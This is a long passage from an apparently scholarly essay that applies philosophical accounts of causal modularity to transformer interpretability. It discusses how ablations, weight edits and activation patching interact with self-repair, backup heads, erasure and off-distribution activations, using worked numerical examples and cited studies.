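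The regulator shows that shared parameters don't prevent someone from fixing one variable at a time. It does not refute Cartwright's claim that nobody can change one of the four laws alone, because that claim concerns the chamber's shape. An engineer can assume the other three laws stay the same when predicting the effect of a regulator, but not when predicting the effect of a wider chamber.

### What the two sides still dispute

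Cartwright does not conclude that we should give up modularity. In modular systems, she says, there is a definite answer to how much an effect would change if an intervention changed its cause by one unit. But she rejects the idea that all causal laws share one feature that makes them causal. Woodward gives priority to a single criterion, whether a relation could be used for manipulation, and lets it override others, such as the transfer of energy, when they conflict.

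This affects which equations count as correct. If Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y are causal laws, Cartwright also counts the reduced form, Z = 7X, as causally correct. Woodward does not accept such an equation alone as a representation of the system. On Cartwright's view, an equation can be causally correct without giving the results of every intervention in the system.

In *Reply to Steel And Pearl* (2010), as quoted by Pearl, Cartwright says that his methods work only for systems whose causal laws fit his way of representing them. In *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright* (2010), Pearl asked her for one problem, preferably with no more than ten variables, that his framework could not express. Such an example would settle whether the framework is general enough, but not whether modularity is part of the meaning of "cause", because a framework might describe the carburettor and still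 leave open whether its laws can be changed separately.

### Overwritten activations and shared weights

Cartwright does not discuss neural networks, but we can apply both of her versions of modularity to a transformer. In an ordinary run, no activation has a private cause, because the prompt and the weights determine everything. But the software that runs the network lets an experimenter add any vector to any activation, or overwrite the activation. If we count this software as part of the system, every activation has a private cause. The experimenter can also choose the added vectors at random and independently, so they have the probabilities that Cartwright could not find for the toaster's bolts. Unlike an engineer, who has to take the toaster apart, the experimenter can restore the original network by no longer adding the vectors.

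Cartwright's theorems apply to linear systems, and a transformer is not linear. Adding a vector to an activation shows how the output responds for that prompt and that size of change, but the response may differ for other prompts or sizes.

Law replacement is more complicated. Overwriting an activation replaces its equation with a constant, much as the hand in Pearl's example overrules gravity for one object. But to change how a component responds, researchers usually edit its weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so one edit changes many equations.

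Suppose a component multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2, and its inputs at three positions are 1, 3 and 5. An experimenter wants it to output 9 at the second position.

| Change | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Overwrite the output at position 2 with 9 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Edit the weight to w = 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

Editing the weight and overwriting give the same output at position 2, but editing the weight also changes the outputs at positions 1 and 3. The edited weight is analogous to the carburettor's geometry, and overwriting is analogous to the flow regulator.

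Name mover head 9.9 uses the same output matrix at all 14 tokens of the sentence about Mary and John, and in every other text the model processes. Editing that matrix to stop the head from copying "Mary" after the final "to" may therefore also change what the head writes after "store". GPT-2 also shares weights between components, using one matrix both to embed tokens at the start and to compute logits at the end. Editing the row for "Mary" changes both the name's input embedding and its score as an answer.

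How far this counts against modularity depends on the choice of variables. Editing head 9.9's output matrix changes one equation if a single variable represents the head's outputs at all positions, but 14 equations if each position has its own variable. The roles in the indirect object circuit are tied to positions (the name movers act at the end of the sentence), so an explanation that uses those roles needs a separate variable for each position.

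A programmer could avoid the sharing by giving each position its own copy of the weights and editing one copy. This is easier than redesigning a carburettor, and it shows that a system with only one equation changed is possible, as law replacement requires. But researchers who change the stored weights are editing a different program, in which all positions share those weights. If overwriting head 9.9's output at the last position lowers the score for "Mary", researchers can't conclude that editing the head's weights would have the same effect, because the edit also applies at the 13 earlier positions, and later layers may use the head's output there.

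## What stays fixed when another component is changed

Overwriting an activation leaves the network's weights unchanged, so every other component still computes the same function of its input. If an experimenter replaces head 9.9's output with zeros, the MLP in that layer receives a different residual stream, but it multiplies the stream by the same matrices and passes it through the same neurons. The intervention changes only one of the full network's structural equations, the one for head 9.9. A transformer with frozen weights therefore meets Hausman and Woodward's condition by construction, whichever activations are overwritten and whatever values replace them, which is more than they require.

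This guarantee covers a component's input-output function, the fixed rule that maps what it reads to what it writes. Researchers usually want to know something else about a component, such as its contribution (what it adds to the answer on a given run), its ablation effect (how much the answer's score falls when they ablate it), or its role label (for example, "name mover").

A component can keep computing the same function while its contribution and ablation effect change and a label that was true of it in the intact network becomes false. Its contribution changes if it receives different input. Its ablation effect can change even when its input and output stay exactly the same, because that effect also depends on how later components respond.

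### A component that opposes another

Take a made-up network in which the answer's score is the sum of two outputs:

P = 1

N = −0.7 × P

score = P + N

In an ordinary run, N writes −0.7 and the score is 0.3. Setting P to 0 also sets N's output to 0, so the score falls to 0. Ablating P lowers the score by only 0.3, although P's direct effect is 1, because N no longer subtracts 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of gap self-repair, but N is only applying the same multiplication to a new input. If the experimenter froze N's output at −0.7 while ablating P, the score would fall by the full 1, from 0.3 to −0.7.

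The label "lowers the answer's score" is true of N in an ordinary run. It is false when P is set to 0, and it would also be false if P wrote −1, because N would then raise the score by 0.7. The label "writes −0.7 times whatever P writes" is true in all three cases.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a similar pattern in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of its preference for the correct verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps, from their value on one statement towards their value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict. At each step, they measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights contributed. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly, and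 for 52 of those 68 it rose as the original signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B reduced the model's margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 in the ordinary run, but added 3.9 after the experimenters had weakened and then reversed the signal.

The slope of such a line resembles the single weight of −0.7 in N's equation, but it combines the effects of every step between the first neurons and the verdict on routes through the later neuron. Several of those steps are non-linear, so the straight line is an approximate finding, and Ahmad and colleagues claim it only between the two values that the statements produce. Beyond the value for the opposite verdict, the response levels off.

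### A component that acts only when another is missing

Now replace N with a backup, B:

P = 1

B = max(0, 1 − P)

score = P + B

In an ordinary run, B writes 0 and the score is 1. Ablating B leaves the score at 1. Ablating P makes B write 1, so the score again stays at 1 and P looks as unnecessary as B. But if P is already ablated, ablating B lowers the score from 1 to 0. B's ablation effect is 0 in the intact network and 1 without P, but its equation is the same in both cases.

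Suppose the network also contains a component Q that adds max(0, P − 2) to the score. Q writes 0 whether P is 1 or 0. An experimenter who studies only the intact network can't tell B from Q, because both write 0 and ablating either has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even if the experimenter also measures how sensitive the output is to each component. A dormant backup may differ from an irrelevant component only after someone removes the component it backs up.

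Gong and colleagues therefore rank heads by how much their ablation effect grows after such a removal. They tested this on the indirect object task by removing the three name movers and looking for the eight known backup heads. Their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best measure from the intact network did so about 67% of the time.

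The table shows what happens to each component's contribution and ablation effect after a change elsewhere. Its function stays the same in every row.

| Component | Function | Change elsewhere | Contribution | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | −0.7 × P | P set to 0 | −0.7, then 0 | −0.7, then 0 |
| B | max(0, 1 − P) | P set to 0 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 |
| P, paired with N | always 1 | N set to 0 | 1, then 1 | 0.3, then 1 |
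| P, paired with B | always 1 | B set to 0 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 1 |

A negative ablation effect means that ablating the component raises the score. For N and B, the last two columns agree because no later component reads their output. P's contribution stays at 1 because its output doesn't change, but its ablation effect depends on whether N or B can change in response.

### When a role label works like a reduced form

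Putting N's equation into the equation for the score gives

score = P − 0.7 × P = 0.3 × P

This equation holds in every ordinary run, whatever P writes, but it is a reduced form, like the earlier one in which the number 7 included Y's coefficient. Here the 0.3 includes N's coefficient, so the label "P raises the score by about a third of its output" is correct only while N is intact. After N is ablated, P raises the score by its whole output.

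A component's role label is like a reduced-form equation if its accuracy depends on other components' functions as well as the component's own. Such a label can be correct for every prompt and still lead to wrong predictions about interventions.

Two labels for head 9.9 illustrate the difference. The label "copies the name it attends to" depends mainly on the head's own value and output weights. The label "supplies the indirect object" also depends on the S-inhibition heads. Without them, head 9.9 may attend to "John" and copy that name instead, which would make the second label false even though the head still applies the same function. The first label also depends somewhat on another component, because the copying test behind it relies on the first MLP layer encoding the names in its usual way.

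Researchers can avoid the problem by using labels that depend only on the weights, but these labels are less informative. Ahmad and colleagues labelled neurons by the words that their outputs favour or suppress, and ablating other components cannot make such a label false. But some neurons with clear labels related to truth or falsity had no effect on the verdict in the ordinary run, and others worked against the correct verdict.

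### Internal states that no prompt produces

B's label also depends on how the network behaves in normal use. If P writes 1 on every prompt, B never writes anything unless an experimenter intervenes. If P writes 0 on some prompts, B supplies the answer on those, so its backup role is part of how the network normally works. Ablating P on a prompt where it writes 1 gives the same result in both cases. A label that fails under ablation may therefore fail only in a state that the network never reaches by itself.

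Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, presented at ICLR 2026, show how easily interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose an activation has two entries, and its natural values fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Patching the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that with enough patches this happens for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods move activations away from their natural distribution in real models: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into simpler features), and swapping a learned part of an activation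 between prompts.

Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer's matrix sends the added vector to zero, for example, the layer's output doesn't change. But divergence can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a circuit answers "yes" if any of three units is active. One unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

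where the h's are the four entries of the activation. The table shows that this unit is silent on every natural input.

| Activation | Sum inside the unit | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Natural "yes": (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Natural "yes": (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Natural "no": (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Natural "no": (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| First "no" plus the average difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

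The average "yes" activation minus the average "no" activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first "no" input makes the circuit answer "yes", as the experimenter expects. But the other two units, which produce every natural "yes", stay inactive. The intervention changes no unit's function, but its success could easily lead the experimenter to a false conclusion about how the circuit normally works.

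Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim being made. The result would be good evidence about what the circuit does with unusual activations, but bad evidence about how it answers natural inputs. They had no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence. They could reduce the overall divergence by adding a penalty when training an intervention, but they note that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

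Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases, in which an intervention succeeds only because of a hidden pathway. In four language models, they planted pathways designed to stay inactive on all the test prompts, so that they could check which successes were false. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. If anything, the false successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

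This weakens the common safeguard of comparing the shifts an intervention causes with the natural variation in activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes this comparison. Its interventions shifted activations about as much at a neighbouring control position as at the position that mattered, but the effects on the model's stated confidence were very different. That is good evidence against general disruption as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only one of the two positions can activate.

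Liu and Chen had more success with a test of neurons further downstream. It limits these neurons to the ranges they show in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, where about 30% of the successes on one task looked suspicious.

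These low rates are evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway, the kind that pushes individual neurons out of range. When such pathways were planted, the test detected 80 to 94% of the false successes. It detected at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural.

### Choosing a less disruptive ablation

Zero ablation can push a component well outside its natural range. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. On the scale Ahmad and colleagues use, the neutral point is 2, halfway between them. Setting the activation to 0 reverses the signal and takes it past the value for false statements.

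Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a way to choose the replacement value. They distinguish two ways ablation can harm performance. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the loss experimenters want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later components may then respond as if to a different prompt, or receive conflicting signals that were absent from training.

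Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to the original ones. Li and Janson search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean output. A constant gives later components no information about the current prompt, so all constants delete the same information. If setting the output to zero does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

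For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage on the indirect object task as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage from these three standard methods seems to come from the replacement value.

Li and Janson accept that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value might convey information to later components. Their method doesn't remove compensation either, since it holds the functions of the other parts of the model fixed but lets their outputs change. Suppose P writes 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and B adds whatever is needed to bring the score to 1. The score then stays at 1 on every prompt if we replace P with any constant from 0 to 1. Optimal ablation therefore gives P an importance of zero, even though P supplies the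 whole score on half the prompts.

### Is a fixed function enough?

The constancy of functions is arguably trivial, because overwriting a variable never changes a program's code, and the same is true of any program. Gallow gives an account on which a correct structural equations model is guaranteed to be modular. On that account, calling the full network modular may mean only that we have written down its equations correctly.

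Researchers don't need an experiment to establish this, but it is useful because it lets them work out the exact result of any combination of overwrites by running the same program. It also rules out one explanation of self-repair, that other components learn a new rule after an ablation. They could do so if the network went on training, but not if its weights are frozen. The guarantee holds only if each component's equation includes everything the component reads. If a diagram leaves out the connection from P to N and gives N's equation as N = −0.7, ablating P will seem to change that equation.

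A defender of modularity might make the opposite objection, that the condition requires only a fixed function. This is right as a reading of Hausman and Woodward, because their condition concerns equations. A change in N's contribution therefore does not violate it.

However, this does not protect explanations that rely on role labels. A researcher who uses the label "name mover" to predict the result of an ablation is relying on a simpler equation between roles instead of the weights. That equation may stop holding when we intervene on other components, as score = 0.3 × P does. Researchers also cannot assume that a component's measured effect is a fixed property of it, because *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model.

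Some researchers explicitly want more than fixed functions. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf hold that features, the concepts a model represents as directions in its activations, support reliable interventions only if changing one does not substantially alter the effects of the others. They propose keeping the directions almost at right angles to achieve this. If we apply the same standard to components, P and N fail it, and so do P and B, because ablating either member of a pair changes the ablation effect of the other, although every function stays the same.

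## Compensation by other components after an ablation

The made-up networks with P, N and B have counterparts in real models. Wang and colleagues found the first in 2022, when they checked whether they had missed any heads in their circuit for the indirect object task.

### The backup name movers

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same job, so Wang and colleagues suspected there might be more name movers than the three they had found. They ablated all three at once. Although these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the model's score for the correct name, the score fell by only 5%, which surprised the researchers.

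Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the ablated network to see which heads now affected the logits directly. Heads that had contributed only slightly before had become the main contributors. After excluding heads already in another group, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and called them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary, but report that the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

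The eight heads behave differently from one another. In the intact network, four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and write much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second. The label "backup name mover" therefore describes the heads' combined effect after the ablation better than their individual behaviour.

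Heads outside this group also changed. The negative name movers lowered the right answer's score less than before the ablation, and one of them, head 10.7, raised it.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. This favors networks that don't depend on any single part. Testing the guess required looking for compensation in a model trained without dropout.

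### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 unfinished statements of fact, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they took the token with the highest logit and measured each layer's direct effect on that logit. They also measured how much the logit fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements per prompt. For most layers and prompts, the ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though an ablation removes the direct effect and may also deprive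 later layers of information they need.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. They defined the total compensation as

compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

Suppose researchers ablate a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 on a logit. A later attention layer's direct effect then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and a later MLP layer's rises from −0.8 to −0.4. The compensatory effect is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, so if the final normalization stays the same, the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. The later layers have made up for 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found roughly this percentage in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

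Few later attention layers compensated. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, the direct effect of layer 20 rose substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation by attention layers the Hydra effect. The rest of the compensation came from late MLP layers that had been lowering the token's score and now lowered it less. The share from each type of layer depended on the depth of the ablated layer. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers.

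Layer 23 also had the strongest relationship between a layer's direct effect and the compensation for its loss, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variation. The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers matter mostly through their effect on later layers, so they have little direct effect to restore, and the last layers have few layers after them to compensate. For every attention layer past the 13th, the slope was below one, so later layers restored only part of the loss.

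It is unclear why a network would learn to cope with damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, so a network benefits from being able to work without it.

Their experiments also do not show which parts of a layer compensate for which. Ablating a whole attention layer removes dozens of heads at once, some of which may be unrelated to the fact in question. Such a large disturbance might also produce responses that the loss of a single head would not.

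### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time, and used ordinary text instead of prompts written for one task. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and ablation reduces it to zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda count as breakage because later components did worse without the head.

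This definition counts repair from any source, including changes in the final normalization, which Rushing and Nanda found to be responsible for a substantial part of it. It covers only direct effects. An S-inhibition head, for example, works mainly by changing where the name mover heads attend, and the formula would not show whether another head had taken over that role.

They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, its training dataset, and ablated each head in turn by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They also tested smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they compared models using the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was greatest. In every model, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers.

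On average the repair was partial, but it varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 22.11 and 20.6, the average pattern of repair was visible despite much scatter. For heads 20.14 and 23.1, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. On some tokens the rest of the network restored almost nothing, while on others it restored more than the head had contributed, so the ablation raised the logit of the correct token. The weak relation that McGrath and colleagues saw in many layers persisted when Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, though they had thought the size of the disturbance might explain it.

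The percentage of a head's direct effect that later components restore differs between heads and between tokens, so researchers can't infer the direct effect from how far the logit falls when they ablate the head. If the percentage were always 70%, they could infer a direct effect of 1 from a fall of 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda think repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it might seem. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually still stands out after repair has hidden much of its effect. But researchers may misjudge borderline heads, and repair can be nearly complete on a narrow task. For example, removing all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, even though they had the largest positive direct effects in the circuit.

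Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups also began to move names. So these heads move names in normal use as well as under intervention, and "backup" describes only their part in the indirect object task.

### Finding backups by removing the heads they back up

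In July 2026, Gong and colleagues used the name movers to test conditional co-ablation, their method for finding backups. They first repeated the original experiment on 96 prompts from a single template. Zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names' logits from 2.57 to 2.29, a fall of 11%. Wang and colleagues had found a fall of 5% using mean ablation and more varied sentences. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

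| Heads | Intact network | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups' contribution tripled, although their weights, and therefore their input-output functions, stayed the same. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads changed slightly more, from lowering the margin in the intact network to raising it after the ablation. These heads include the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already found to oppose the right answer less after an ablation. Some of the change may also come from the final normalization, because Gong and colleagues used each run's own divisor. The eight backups that take over from the three name movers account for only about half of the change among the remaining heads.

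Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by how much their ablation effect grows once the name movers are removed. It measures growth because some heads are important whether or not the name movers are present, and these have a large effect after the removal without being backups. The method measures effects over all tokens, giving more weight to those to which the intact model assigns higher probability, so it doesn't require the correct answer. Someone must still choose which heads to remove.

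The success rates given earlier, 94% for this method and 67% for the best intact-network measure, are scores of 0.941 and 0.665 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal scored 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing the network before and after the removal. Even with a score of 0.941, other heads are mixed in with the known backups near the top of the ranking, because only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups. Four of the top eight heads were known backups, and six of the eight known backups were in the top 20.

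Gong and colleagues tested whether any equally severe damage would have exposed the same heads. They examined 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal harmed performance on the task, and in how much it changed the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the method's average score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups thus respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but their location doesn't explain the result, since the method still scored 0.909 when the candidates came only from those layers.

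### Why a backup can look irrelevant

In the previous section, backup B and the irrelevant component Q were hard to tell apart because both wrote zero. Gong and colleagues prove that the problem can also arise when the backup is active. In a simplified version of their example, the score is

score = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing, and b, the backup's activation, is 1. The network also contains an irrelevant head, which has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the equation.

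While the primary heads are present, (1 − q) is zero, so b does not affect the score. Ablating the backup leaves the score at 1, and the score's sensitivity to small changes in b is zero. Both results would be the same for the irrelevant head. Once the primary heads are ablated, the score equals b. Ablating the backup then lowers the score from 1 to 0, whereas ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

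The proof applies to measures based on a head's own activation, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. Real backups can be detectable in the intact network by other measures. In GPT-2 small, the known backups give an average attention weight of 0.19 to the correct name from the end of the sentence, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this weight alone scored 0.96, slightly better than conditional co-ablation. But a researcher has to know what name movers do before looking for this pattern, so this method would not help find backups for a role nobody has described.

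A second trace of the backup heads takes less knowledge to detect. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers across prompts, and this ranking scored 0.93. So before the ablation, the backups in GPT-2 small have little effect on the answer but are clearly distinguishable from irrelevant heads.

### Preventing the backups from responding

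A rise in the backups' contribution does not by itself show that they keep the score up, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so some of the repair depends on the backups' response. This drop is about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had risen, perhaps because other heads responded when the backups could not.

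When Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads at the top of their own ranking, the margin fell by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with large variation between samples. But a large drop doesn't show that the frozen heads are known backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a standard gradient-based method lowered the margin by 1.36, although none of them was on Wang and colleagues' list of eight backups. Gong and colleagues therefore use freezing to check whether a set of heads contributes to the repair, not to measure each head's share. The 1.36 drop is also a reason to doubt that the list is complete.

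The backups respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time, the backups' average output grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and finally 1.15 times its normal size. Their direct contribution tripled while their output grew by only 15%, so they must have compensated mainly by changing the content of their output rather than its size.

Backups have been documented only for this one task, so for other tasks Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with measurements made by freezing heads. They removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads from GPT-2 small and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. The ranking agreed with these measurements better than chance in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method is much better at finding the known backups than at predicting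 which heads will contribute to repair in general.

### Larger models and other tasks

Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters and from tasks with short, definite answers.

| Study | Models | What the researchers ablated | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Three name movers together | Indirect object task |
| McGrath and colleagues | Chinchilla, 7 billion | One layer at a time | Statements of fact |
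| Rushing and Nanda | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, up to 7 billion | One head at a time | Ordinary text |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 small and eight others, up to 8 billion | Sets of three or four heads, then others | Indirect object task; repeated random tokens |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 9 billion | One or two neurons | True and false statements |

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested whether compensation changes with model size. They used the indirect object task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they identified retrieval heads, which do the same job as name movers, and zeroed more and more of them, starting with those with the largest direct effects.

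Ten heads may contribute more in one model than in another, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same loss of direct effect, 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the margin slightly higher than before the ablation. In the largest, it restored about 0.12 logits, so the output still lost about 0.38.

In the smallest model, much of the repair came from later heads that normally suppress the answer and did so less after the ablation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured the response of heads that were neither targets of the ablation nor suppressors, this time at a loss of about 0.8 logits. These heads offset about 80% of the loss that remained after the change in suppression in the smallest model, compared with 9% in the largest. The share was already about 10% at 2.8 billion parameters. Large models can still have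 backups, because these figures are net totals, in which some heads' harmful changes can cancel other heads' helpful ones. Gupta and colleagues report that selected backup responses still protected the answer at every size.

Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second model family, OPT, but again on the indirect object task. If the trend holds more widely, ablations should underestimate a head's direct effect less in large models than in small ones. But size can't be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the loss in a 7-billion-parameter model. They ablated whole layers, used a different kind of model and tested factual recall, and any of these differences might matter.

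They also damaged heads without switching them off, by rounding the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers with a deliberately crude method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Compensation therefore also occurs when the damaged heads still produce output. Unlike ablation, rounding changes the damaged heads' input-output functions, but the heads that compensate keep theirs.

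A behaviour can also survive the loss of a component without any other component changing its contribution. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that take both images and text, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the model's answer in some examples, and in 85.5% of these, ablating any one of the heads alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. The heads in Qwen-VL may together have added more to the answer's score than it needed to stay in the lead. The answer can then survive the loss of any one head, even if the other 20 contribute exactly what they did before. To distinguish such redundancy from self-repair, researchers have to measure whether the remaining heads' contributions changed.

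In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied when five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters still gave the right answer to prompts with missing, replaced or misspelled words. They describe this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. In causal terms, damaging a prompt changes the network's input but, unlike an ablation, leaves its equations unchanged. A 32-billion-parameter model's ability to answer correctly despite spelling mistakes therefore doesn't show how its other heads would respond if one were ablated.

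## Erasure by later components, and whether compensation is a reaction

An answer can survive an ablation because a later component starts to support it, which looks like a reaction to the ablation, or because a later component that worked against it in the intact network stops doing so. The compensatory effect that McGrath and colleagues calculated adds the two together.

### How erasure hides a component's effect

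In the earlier network with P and N, P writes 1 and N writes −0.7 times whatever P writes. Ablating P also removes N's opposition, so the score falls by less than P contributed. McGrath and colleagues call this kind of opposition "erasure", and Rushing and Nanda call its disappearance "anti-erasure".

Erasure requires a causal link from P to N. If an earlier component drove both, and P had no effect on N, their contributions would still have opposite signs on every ordinary run. But ablating P would leave N's −0.7 in place, and the score would fall by the full 1. Researchers therefore can't identify erasure from opposing contributions alone.

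McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how erasure differs from a true backup. An outside input u sets x = u, and the output is y = x + f. Under erasure, f = −x. With a backup, f is 0 when x = u, and u otherwise. The table shows both cases for u = 3.

| Network | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 3 | 0 | 3 |
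| Backup, x ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In both networks, x has a direct effect of 3, and ablating it does not change the answer. But x supplies the whole answer in the backup network and never affects the answer in the erasure network. Finding a large direct effect and a small ablation effect is therefore not enough to tell backup from erasure.

### MLP layers and neurons that lower the top score

The late MLP layers that compensated in the Chinchilla model were erasers of this kind. After an ablation, their effects kept the same pattern but became smaller. McGrath and colleagues point out that neurons in such layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because they respond to the network's own computations. A label for such a neuron would have to mention other components.

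Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to single neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. On many of these tokens, the neuron that did most of the repair had lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the score, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed that the neuron lowered it.

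A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but in over 40% of the cases Rushing and Nanda examined, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in such a layer hardly respond, while many of the others change slightly, and these small changes largely cancel out.

These neurons also differ from text to text. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens, so it would be misleading to label any of them "the neuron that erases head 10.11". Rushing and Nanda suspect they are connected to suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens regardless of which component promoted them.

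### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

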